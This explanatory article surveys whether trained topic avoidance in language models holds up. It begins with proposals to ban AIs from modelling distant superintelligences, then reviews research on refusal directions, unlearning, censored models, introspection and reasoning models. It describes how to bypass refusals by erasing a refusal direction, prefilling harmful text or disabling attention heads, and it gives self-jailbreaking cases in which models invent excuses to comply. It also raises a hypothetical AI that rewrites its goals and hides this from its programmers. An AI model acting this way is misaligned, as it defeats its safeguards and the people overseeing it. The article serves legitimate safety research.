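# How durable is trained topic avoidance in language models, and could an AI be committed never to model particular agents?

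## What would it mean to train an AI never to think about certain agents?

Topic avoidance is any trained tendency of an AI system not to discuss, reason about or know about a given subject. Most chatbot users have seen a mild form, such as a model declining to give instructions for a crime. Some writers on AI safety have proposed a far stronger form for advanced systems, in which the AI never thinks about certain agents at all. They mainly mean distant superintelligences, which are minds far more capable than any human's, in places the AI cannot observe. These writers worry that merely modelling such a mind could give it power over the AI.

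### The threat and the proposal

The worry grew out of an argument about threats that need no communication. *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia-style article on the history of that argument, gives a version with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice knows this because she has read Bob's source code, so she has a reason to pay even though Bob cannot send her any message. This is acausal extortion, a supposed threat from an agent that cannot communicate with its target. It works only if the target models that agent and its demand, so Bob's policy would have given Alice no reason to pay if she had never read the code.

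In 2010, a user called Roko argued on Less Wrong, a community blog, that a future AI might punish people who had imagined it and not helped to build it. Most of the people who first discussed the argument rejected it. Commenters replied that once such an AI existed, punishing anyone for past decisions would use resources and change nothing. Some decision theories do allow an agent to carry out the punishment, because they treat its choice as correlated with other agents' models of it, but even then the two sides need detailed and reliable knowledge of each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded Less Wrong, wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target even by trying. His reply depends on how little humans know, so it is less reassuring about an AI that can model other minds in much finer detail.

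*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, advises developers to keep any AI short of a "Sovereign" (a full-scale autonomous system) from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. It describes one attack in detail. Suppose the AI's goals refer to the causes of its inputs, for example to what the programmers behind its keyboard commands really want. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of this AI, each with the same experiences. The AI cannot tell whether it is the original, and the copies outnumber the original, so it concludes that it is probably a copy. If so, the "programmers" behind its inputs are whatever the simulator chooses to make them.

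In this scenario, the AI's own model of the distant mind causes the harm, without any signal passing between them. Yudkowsky says the distant mind would rather have the AI believe in the simulations than spend computation running them. The attack works only if the AI reasons about what causes its observations, has goals that shift with its beliefs about its surroundings, and expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use the sort of decision theory that lets Bob threaten Alice.

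Yudkowsky listed other dangers. The AI might model a superintelligence that threatens to do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals and hides the change from its programmers. A detailed enough model of a hostile mind might itself act as one and break out of the part of the system running it. Modelling an alien civilisation closely enough might also create beings that can suffer, a wrong that Yudkowsky calls "mindcrime". Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* traces all of these dangers to one capability, the psychological modelling of other agents.

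He thought a limited AI could work under the ban, because no known task requires it to think about distant superintelligences. He also saw that the ban would be hard to achieve, because it has to remove a subject that a capable AI would otherwise come to unprompted, for instance while working out why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) named this kind of ban. An epistemic exclusion keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, or confines it to deliberately crude models of that part. An AI that can reflect on and alter itself must also have no preference for removing the limit. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an epistemic exclusion. The obvious difficulty is that most facts connect to many others. An AI that predicts everything in the world except the contents of your basement would probably develop something that functions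 as a basement model under another description, since that improves its other predictions. A mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would have to ignore the rule that a number is divisible by nine when its digits add up to nine, and would have trouble if asked to calculate 3 times 111.

Practical exclusions might not need to be perfect, as Yudkowsky also noted, and distant aliens seem easier to exclude than the basement. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* points out that no aliens are visible, so leaving them out should not distort the rest of the AI's picture of the world. That seems right for everyday prediction, but an AI that tried to explain why no aliens are visible would have to think about aliens.

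The "behaviorist genie" in that article's title extends the ban from distant superintelligences to minds in general. A genie here is an AI that carries out orders of limited scope. A behaviorist genie may model minds only through an approved class of models, though it could still be extremely good at physics and engineering. The risk of extortion is only one reason for this restriction. An AI that understands its programmers poorly is also badly placed to manipulate them, and one that understands minds poorly, including its own, would find it harder to improve itself.

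Arbital describes two ways to build such an AI. An AI that can modify itself might detect when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and route it to the approved models. Alternatively, developers might use a fixed, well-understood algorithm and have human monitors approve each new subject, and the monitors would never approve distant superintelligences. The monitors could be overwhelmed if the system tried to open a new human-modelling domain every second. The restriction would also rule out some obvious ways of getting an AI to learn what people value, and one commenter on the article doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness. Yudkowsky's later fiction *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* includes the idea, under the name "Behaviorism", among some fifteen design rules for a limited AI, and allows that the attempt might fail and that the other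 rules would then have to limit the harm. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* objects more strongly that a capable AI would notice the block and remove it.

### What a ban could demand

"Never think about X" can mean several things, and a system could satisfy one of them while failing the others. Under refusal, the model declines the request, regardless of what it computed or wrote beforehand. Under exclusion, it never considers the question, even privately. Under ignorance, it lacks the concepts it would need to consider the question.

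Training an AI to refuse to discuss acausal extortion does not protect it. The threat operates through what the target models, and an AI that works out the demand in full before declining to discuss it has already done the modelling. Training it never to think about the subject would protect it, but the system would need some way of recognising the subject in order to avoid it. The behaviorist genie, for example, must be able to detect when it starts to model a human or a distant civilisation. Some part of the system must therefore contain a description of what the rest may not think about. An AI that lacked the relevant concepts would not need this kind of detector, but those concepts (agent, prediction, threat, copy) have many ordinary uses, and without them it would be a poor assistant for almost anything involving people.

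### How developers train a language model, and where avoidance goes in

Today's evidence comes from language models, which are neural networks that predict text. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts in stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using a fairly typical small-scale recipe. In pretraining, each model repeatedly predicted the next token (a word or part of one) across 500 billion tokens of web text, while the training procedure adjusted the parameters to improve the predictions. A shorter stage called midtraining added 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant.

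That behaviour comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them about safety, and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 26,000 of them about safety. The conversations came to roughly 4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what the models had already been trained on. Models learn ordinary refusals in this short final stage, usually after they have already learned whatever the web contains about the subject.

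A reasoning model gets additional training so that it writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, the reasoning version goes through fine-tuning on examples, then preference tuning on pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning and conversational versions start from the same base model, so the differences between them come from training after pretraining.

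Refusal training happens during fine-tuning. A common version for reasoning models is deliberative alignment, described in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). A stronger model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and a reply, and developers then fine-tune the target model on both. *STAR-1* (2025) uses this method with written policies for eight categories of harm. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), such training aims to make a model respond as if safety instructions were in the prompt when they are not. It may produce very good refusals, but it also teaches the model to think about the forbidden subject, at least long enough to identify it and find the rule that applies, which is nearly the opposite of training the model never to think about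 it.

Unlearning aims at ignorance after the fact: it changes a trained model so that the model behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the general problem as minimising a sum of two losses,

forget loss + γ × retain loss,

where the forget loss penalises remaining knowledge of the target material, the retain loss penalises damage to everything else, and γ sets the balance. In one widely used method, representation misdirection, the forget loss is the squared distance ‖M(x) − c·u‖². Here M(x) is the model's internal activity while it processes a forbidden text x, u is a random vector and c a scaling factor. Training thus drives the model's internal response to the material towards noise.

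Wang and colleagues found that unlearning can suppress a model's correct answers while leaving the relevant knowledge in its reasoning. They tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Unlearning cut its accuracy from 61.8 to 30.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but 19.7 percent of its chains of thought still contained relevant knowledge or pointed towards the right option. They then applied the same push towards noise to the model's chains of thought about the material, and called the goal "unthinking". This reduced the share of chains of thought that leaked knowledge or answers to about 1 percent. The first version of this training also destroyed the model's mathematical ability, with scores of zero on three hard reasoning tests, until they added a term to preserve its mathematical reasoning.

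Of the methods in use, training on the chain of thought comes closest to exclusion, but forbidden reasoning can be absent for other reasons. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested the unthinking method on a different task, forgetting invented authors, and the model produced incoherent text on 95 to 100 percent of questions about them. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses a separate detector, which reads the chain of thought sentence by sentence, cuts it at the first leak, and inserts a learned signal that steers the model into saying it does not know. On the largest set, of 400 questions, the detector found something to cut every time, so the model had begun to recall the forbidden facts on each question, even though the result looks like clean avoidance. This is roughly the detect-and-route design that Arbital sketched for the behaviorist genie, with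 the detector outside the model, and it interrupts forbidden reasoning only after that reasoning has begun.

Data filtering aims to keep a model ignorant of a topic by removing material on it before pretraining. Tice and colleagues did this with a blocklist covering general discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds, such as evil AI systems and HAL 9000. They replaced the 9.3 percent of pretraining data it flagged with other text, but kept basic knowledge about AI.

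### What researchers have tested

That filtering experiment is the closest thing in the literature to withholding the idea of a dangerous agent from a model, but Tice and colleagues used it to test whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. The base models trained on filtered text chose the misaligned option in 31 percent of test scenarios, compared with 45 percent for models trained on ordinary text. They did not test whether the filtered models could still reason about a hostile superintelligence if a problem required it.

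No published experiment appears to have tested a ban on modelling agents. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) studied the underlying ability and found that disturbing a very small set of parameters tied to theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe and want, also harmed the models' understanding of language. That fits Yudkowsky's concern about connected facts, though a crude disturbance of parameters is weak evidence about what careful training could do. Other work takes the opposite approach to a ban and tests models on the reasoning that acausal extortion would exploit. The questions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) include whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself, and how to act when facing a being that predicts one's choices.

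The experiments that bear on durability concern harmful requests, hazardous knowledge, politically censored subjects, and named people, real or invented. They are evidence about distant superintelligences only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for subjects with no fixed vocabulary and no list of facts to remove, such as distant superintelligences.

### Durability and the pressures on it

Durability is how well an avoidance holds under a particular pressure, so a claim that an avoidance is durable should name the pressure. Wang and colleagues, for instance, measured what their method leaves in the chain of thought, but they did not test whether later fine-tuning brings the forgotten material back, so the method's durability under fine-tuning is unknown. The usual measure of durability is the rate of lapses, where a lapse is one occasion on which a system does what its avoidance training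 was meant to prevent. A rate that suits a company worried about embarrassing answers might be far too high for a ban on modelling extortionists.

Longer reasoning puts pressure on trained avoidance because it gives a model more chances to drift into a subject or argue itself out of a refusal. Rewording does too, since a model may avoid a topic under its usual name but take it up when it is described in other words. Further training matters even when nobody is attacking the model, because developers keep training the systems they have. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's international report, says that improvements in capability come increasingly from work done after the initial training, so an avoidance put in early must survive that later work. The remaining pressure is re-derivation, in which a model infers an idea that was absent from its training or has been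 removed. This may be the most serious pressure for the proposal on distant superintelligences, since Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently advanced AI to arrive at the question without anyone's help.

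## Does training a model not to discuss a topic stop it from thinking about it?

It mostly does not, at least in the models whose internals researchers have examined. Refusal training changes what a model does after it recognises a topic, but usually leaves intact its ability to recognise the topic and the information it has learned.

Researchers can look for "thinking" in the chain of thought, if the developer makes it available, and in the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The two can differ, so a chain of thought that never mentions a topic does not show that the model computed nothing about it.

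### How refusal works inside a chat model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In Qwen3-8B, a widely studied open model, each list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that the activations lie further along a direction when its concept is present in the text.

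Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the direction that corresponds to refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

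"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, it calculated the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions just after the instruction. It then kept the direction that controlled refusal best while disturbing the model least. Erasing that direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

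After the erasure, the models could immediately write about the forbidden subjects without being given any new information. Refusal training had therefore not removed their knowledge of those subjects.

The effect varied more between models than the paper's title suggests. After the direction was permanently removed, Qwen 14B complied with 84 percent of a separate set of 159 harmful requests, but Llama-2 70B complied with only 4 percent, when both ran with their standard system prompts (the developer's written instructions to the model). Without that prompt, Llama-2 70B complied with 63 percent. In some models, refusal evidently did not depend on this direction alone.

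Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The directions for these were clearly different, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them raised its refusals in nearly the same way, so the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed safety refusals but left roughly 30 to 50 percent of the refusals in several other categories. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, found that the direction controls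 refusal less reliably in reasoning models, because they make part of the decision while writing the chain of thought.

Safety training also mainly affected the start of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared how likely a safety-trained model and its base model, which had no safety training, were to produce each token of a set of harmful answers. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96 percent of its replies to harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the test requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers began its reply with an apology and a refusal. When a reply already began with harmful text, safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

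Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People do not naturally write answers that start to comply and then refuse, so training puts little pressure on the model to change anything beyond the opening. Developers can partly correct this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses unsafe text at each position in a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 under the standard method. That makes refusal harder to bypass, but the paper measured the suppression of text. A model can keep harmful text out of a whole reply while still representing everything that text would have contained.

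### Recognising a topic and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent whether an instruction is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so training could change what a model refuses without changing what it recognizes. The paper compared activations at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Activations at the first point grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to comply, while those at the second grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

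According to an online summary, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the activations along either direction can make the model refuse. To distinguish the two, the researchers followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. The model switched to "Certainly" when they pushed along the harmfulness direction, but generally stayed with "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction. The refusal direction therefore makes a model decline without changing its assessment of the request.

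The same separation appears when safety measures fail. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks weaken the refusal signal while the model still registers the request as harmful, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its internal assessment of them. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the same structure appears in five model families. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal of harm became clearer as a harmful reply went on, although it showed up well only at special formatting tokens that the researchers inserted.

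In these models, detecting a harmful request triggers a polite refusal, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it also stops other computation about the subject. A system that did stop after flagging the topic might be safe from acausal extortion, because a short label such as "this request is harmful" is much less than a train of thought about the subject. The behaviorist genie was meant to work this way, and the separation of recognition from refusal at least suggests that a network can keep a detector separate from the response to it.

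Researchers can also easily overstate what a model represents. They often test for a concept by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the model's activations. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on politically sensitive questions and got perfect accuracy on the training examples. Probes trained to separate food from technology scored just as well, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because 48 examples are too few to constrain a classifier with thousands of inputs. It is more informative to train a probe on some sensitive subjects and test it on another. Accuracy then ranged from 94 to 100 percent at each model's best layer, compared with about 50 percent for shuffled labels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution in drawing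 conclusions from information found in a network. A probe can show that a model distinguishes a topic, but it takes other evidence to show that the model uses the distinction.

### What politically censored models still know

Models from Chinese developers are a useful test case because their training makes them avoid particular subjects, many of which are matters of historical fact. This avoidance is also more realistic than the kind researchers usually create in the laboratory, because the models weren't built as experiments.

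*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. The researchers applied it to DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused questions about Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights, censorship and the Chinese political system, all of which the original Llama model would discuss. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics did not reveal these.

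The refusals often came with what Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, call thought suppression, in which the chain of thought ends as soon as it begins. They tested three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75 percent of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, compared with about 5 percent or fewer of harmful prompts and ordinary ones. They refused 25 to 44 percent of the sensitive prompts, nearly always without reasoning. On a further third or more, they skipped the reasoning but answered anyway, often in line with the Chinese government's position.

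Of the behaviors seen in released models, stopping the written reasoning when a subject comes up looks most like exclusion. But the model must identify the subject from the prompt before it can skip the reasoning. Cyberey and Evans found a direction in the activations that tracked the skipping. When they reversed it, the model reasoned normally and used knowledge it had all along to explain why the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests are a taboo subject in China.

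Skipping the reasoning does not seem to cause the refusals, either. In a balanced set of 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, Rager and colleagues found thought suppression in 96 percent of the refusals. But only 60 percent of the responses with thought suppression were refusals, and the rest included short, harmless answers. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 innocent questions, it refused three. The empty chain of thought made an apology somewhat more likely, but it mostly accompanied refusals without causing them.

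The full-size DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, can write about a subject in its chain of thought and then refuse to discuss it in its answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects taken from an archive of censored articles. Twelve produced an error or a blank reply. For every other subject, the chain of thought contained at least one keyword from the prompt, but in 72 cases the final answer contained none. Counting keywords is a crude measure, since a chain of thought that merely restates the question would also contain them.

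The avoidance seems to depend heavily on a model's particular training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored about 13 percent of them. Part of the gap exists because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had censored, but it is large enough to suggest that much of R1's avoidance arose in its own later training.

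Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of retained knowledge in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They wrote 90 questions on 12 censored subjects and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers should contain. Over ten attempts at each question, a censored 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stated 26 percent of the facts correctly. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it stated 73 percent. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have held them already. No method they tested eliminated every false answer.

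A censored model showed signs of the same knowledge even without fine-tuning. When the researchers presented its own answers as another model's, it picked out the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The training had changed what the model said about Tiananmen or Falun Gong, but it could still tell a true account from a false one.

The choice of questions somewhat favours this conclusion, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over those they always refused. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about subjects on which a model never reveals any knowledge. Two of their methods also worked on much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, so the retained knowledge is not limited to small models.

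Whether a model avoids a subject can also depend on the language of the question, which suggests that training did not remove the knowledge. Frank found that GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of his sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss some of the same subjects in Chinese. Another Chinese model, Yi-1.5-9B, distinguished the sensitive subjects internally but never refused to discuss them in English. Frank calls the link from recognising a subject to responding in a certain way "routing", and argues that training installs routing separately from recognition.

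His attempt to remove the routing had mixed results. In three models, he erased the direction for political sensitivity, and accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, far short of his claim in the abstract that this "eliminates censorship." In a fourth, Qwen3-8B, the refusals disappeared, but the model described the wrong event in 39 percent of its responses, for example substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. In that model, the signal that marks a subject as sensitive seems to be entangled with knowledge of the subject. This is the only result here that resembles ignorance, and it came from damaging the model after the censorship training, not from the training itself.

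Frank also followed the Qwen family over three generations. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, the September 2024 model refused 6 percent of the time, the April 2025 model 25 percent, and the February 2026 model never. Over the same period the answers became more slanted. Their average score from an automated judge rose from 4.33 to 5.00, on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). The sample is small and such judges are unreliable on fine distinctions, but the direction of the change is clear enough. Someone who counted only refusals would have concluded that the newest models no longer avoid these subjects.

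On the scale of refusal, exclusion and ignorance, the censored models reach only refusal. The newest Qwen models don't reach even that, since they discuss the subject freely and misrepresent it. Political censorship only needs to control what readers see, so a model that knows all about Tiananmen and says nothing serves that purpose well.

### Telling a model not to think about something

Another way to study thought directly is to instruct a model about its own thinking and measure whether its activations reflect the instruction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in experiments first published in 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mainly tested whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model while it was working and asked whether it noticed anything.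 Some models sometimes noticed and correctly named the concept.

Lindsey also found that models could change how strongly a concept was represented in their activations when he told them to think about it or gave them an incentive to. So a model has some influence over what it represents, separate from what it writes. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, generally showed the most introspective awareness of the models tested, but Lindsey describes it as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

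This gives some support to the idea of exclusion, because a system with no control over its own representations could not keep a ban on thinking about a subject. But such control is a matter of degree, and exclusion requires the subject to be absent. An instruction not to think about a subject also has to name it, which makes the model process it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of an elephant. Training could in principle avoid this problem, since a trained habit needs no reminder in the prompt, but these experiments changed only the model's instructions, not its training. They show partial control for the length of a conversation, which falls well short of exclusion.

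Follow-up work has focused more on whether models notice changes to their activations than on whether they can control them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the tests on large open models. The models could tell that something unusual had happened to their activations, but often could not identify the added concept and tended to guess common, concrete words. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected a moderate share of the added concepts and never reported one when there was none. The ability was strongest when the model was acting as its trained assistant character, which suggests that the ability comes more from later stages of training than from pretraining.

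Both results matter for a system that is supposed to monitor and control its own thoughts. Such a system would need to identify the subject it was thinking about as well as detect that something was unusual, and the open models were bad at identifying the subject. The comparison is loose, because an artificially added concept may be harder to identify than one the model reached through its own reasoning.

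### Penalising the chain of thought

Developers could also penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions the topic. This penalty acts on the wording, so the model may still reason about the topic even after its chain of thought stops mentioning it.

The censored models give good reason to doubt that training a model not to discuss a topic stops it from thinking about it. The small DeepSeek models wrote no reasoning on most sensitive prompts but still had the knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues found that switching the written reasoning on or off made no significant difference to how honest the Qwen3 models were, so the models did not need a chain of thought to produce false answers. The "unthinking" method goes deeper than a penalty on words, but its low leak rate also measures only what appeared in the text. That evidence suggests the method goes beyond refusal and mostly keeps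 the topic out of the chain of thought, but it may or may not stop the model from thinking about the topic.

To test convincingly whether training has excluded a subject from a model's thinking, researchers would need to give the model a problem that thinking about the subject would help solve, without naming the subject, and then look for it in both the activations and the text. The censorship studies used an easier test, asking about Tiananmen by name, which cues the model to start avoiding the subject.

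## Does refusal survive long chains of reasoning?

Whether refusal survives long reasoning depends on how the model was trained to reason. Models trained to reason only on subjects such as mathematics and code often start to refuse and then reason their way to complying. Models also trained to reason about safety rules usually refuse more reliably when they reason for longer, though they still sometimes comply when they should refuse.

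An ordinary chat model has to commit to refusing or complying within the first few words of its reply. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it replies, and in that text it can recognize a disguised request or rationalize helping with it.

### How models talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested reasoning models that developers had made by training safety-trained chat models further in mathematics, science or code. The training material they examined was harmless and unrelated to safety. They gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without trying to trick it. The original chat models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5 percent of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 60 and 95 percent.

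The change appeared in several model families, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and after both fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. One of the affected models, s1.1, had trained on only 1,000 examples. Yet when Yong and Bach asked the models to label each harmful request as safe or unsafe, the models still correctly answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 percent of the time.

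A jailbreak is a user's trick for getting a model past its safety training. Yong and Bach call it self-jailbreaking when the model comes up with the trick itself in its chain of thought. One model, asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, noted that the request was a problem, then supposed that it came from a security professional testing the shop's defences. Nothing in the prompt suggested this. In other chains of thought, models assumed that the question was hypothetical or that the user was writing a story. The models do not seem to have copied these excuses, since Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases in s1.1's training data.

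They also tested whether the excuses caused the compliance or merely accompanied it. For 102 hand-identified excuses, they measured the model's activations along two directions, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful the request seemed. They then went back to the point just before each excuse and had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences barely changed either score.

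Self-jailbreaking is only part of the explanation, because just 20 to 60 percent of the unsafe answers followed a chain of thought that contained such an excuse. In the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, the activations already leaned strongly towards compliance at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, whereas those of the original chat model leaned strongly away from it. Some of the damage therefore looks like the general weakening of refusal that fine-tuning can cause. Yong and Bach also fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, so their main result shows that a fairly short chain of thought is enough for this failure, but it doesn't show that longer ones are worse.

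Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 with some safety examples mixed in, each showing the reasoning from a written policy to a reply. About 50 examples were enough to bring refusals above 95 percent, with no loss of ability in mathematics or science. However, about 37 percent of the retrained model's safe responses still had an excuse for complying in the chain of thought. The model refused anyway because it had become less compliant overall. These responses count as successful refusals, but they would be lapses under an exclusion, which would also cover the reasoning.

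### The refusal cliff

If these models recognise harmful requests, the refusal must get lost at some point between recognition and answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for that point. They trained it on the model's activations at the end of 256 examples, some ending in refusals and others in ordinary help. The probe estimates the probability that the model will refuse, which they call the refusal score. They then calculated this score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the chain of thought.

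In models with poor safety records, the score rose as the model read the request and reasoned about it, then levelled off at about the same level as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, which are mostly fixed formatting that closes the chain of thought. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

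The probe may partly detect harmful subjects rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its examples of help all came from ordinary conversations. If so, the high scores during the reasoning would show only that the model recognised the harm, which Yong and Bach had already found by simply asking.

The interventions are better evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching these off reduced harmful answers to below 10 percent in poorly aligned models. Safety training on only the examples with the largest cliffs, less than 2 percent of the data, worked about as well as training on the full safety dataset. Like the 50 examples that repaired s1.1, this suggests that the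 models had kept most of what they needed to refuse.

Yin and colleagues also cut the chain of thought short and made the models answer at once. The cliff shrank and the models refused more often, so longer reasoning did make refusal less likely in these models.

### Where a reasoning model decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether four open reasoning models settle whether to refuse as soon as they have read the prompt, so that the chain of thought makes no difference. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five test sets, and added 500 more borderline ones for this analysis. For each prompt, the model wrote five separate chains of thought, and then five separate answers for each chain. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

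They then compared two standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. One covers all the answers to a prompt, and the other covers only the answers that follow a single chain of thought. Suppose a model writes two chains of thought for a prompt, and every answer scores 0 after the first chain and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0 within each chain but 0.5 across all the answers, because the score depends entirely on which chain the model wrote. If half the answers after each chain scored 0 and half scored 1, both standard deviations would be 0.5, and the choice of chain would make no difference.

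| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers after one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought reduced uncertainty about whether the model would refuse in all four models tested, so the reasoning affects refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost no uncertainty remained once the chain was complete. In the two DeepSeek models, about half remained, so the same reasoning could still lead to either a refusal or a harmful answer.

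Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the chain the outcome becomes settled. For each of two models, they took 32 prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the chain. They kept the first sentence of a chain and had the model write the rest ten times, then kept the first two sentences, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the ten outcomes often agreed after a single sentence. One opening sentence could lead to nearly full compliance, while another with almost the same meaning led to 15 refusals out of 15. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the other DeepSeek model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes converged gradually over the whole chain.

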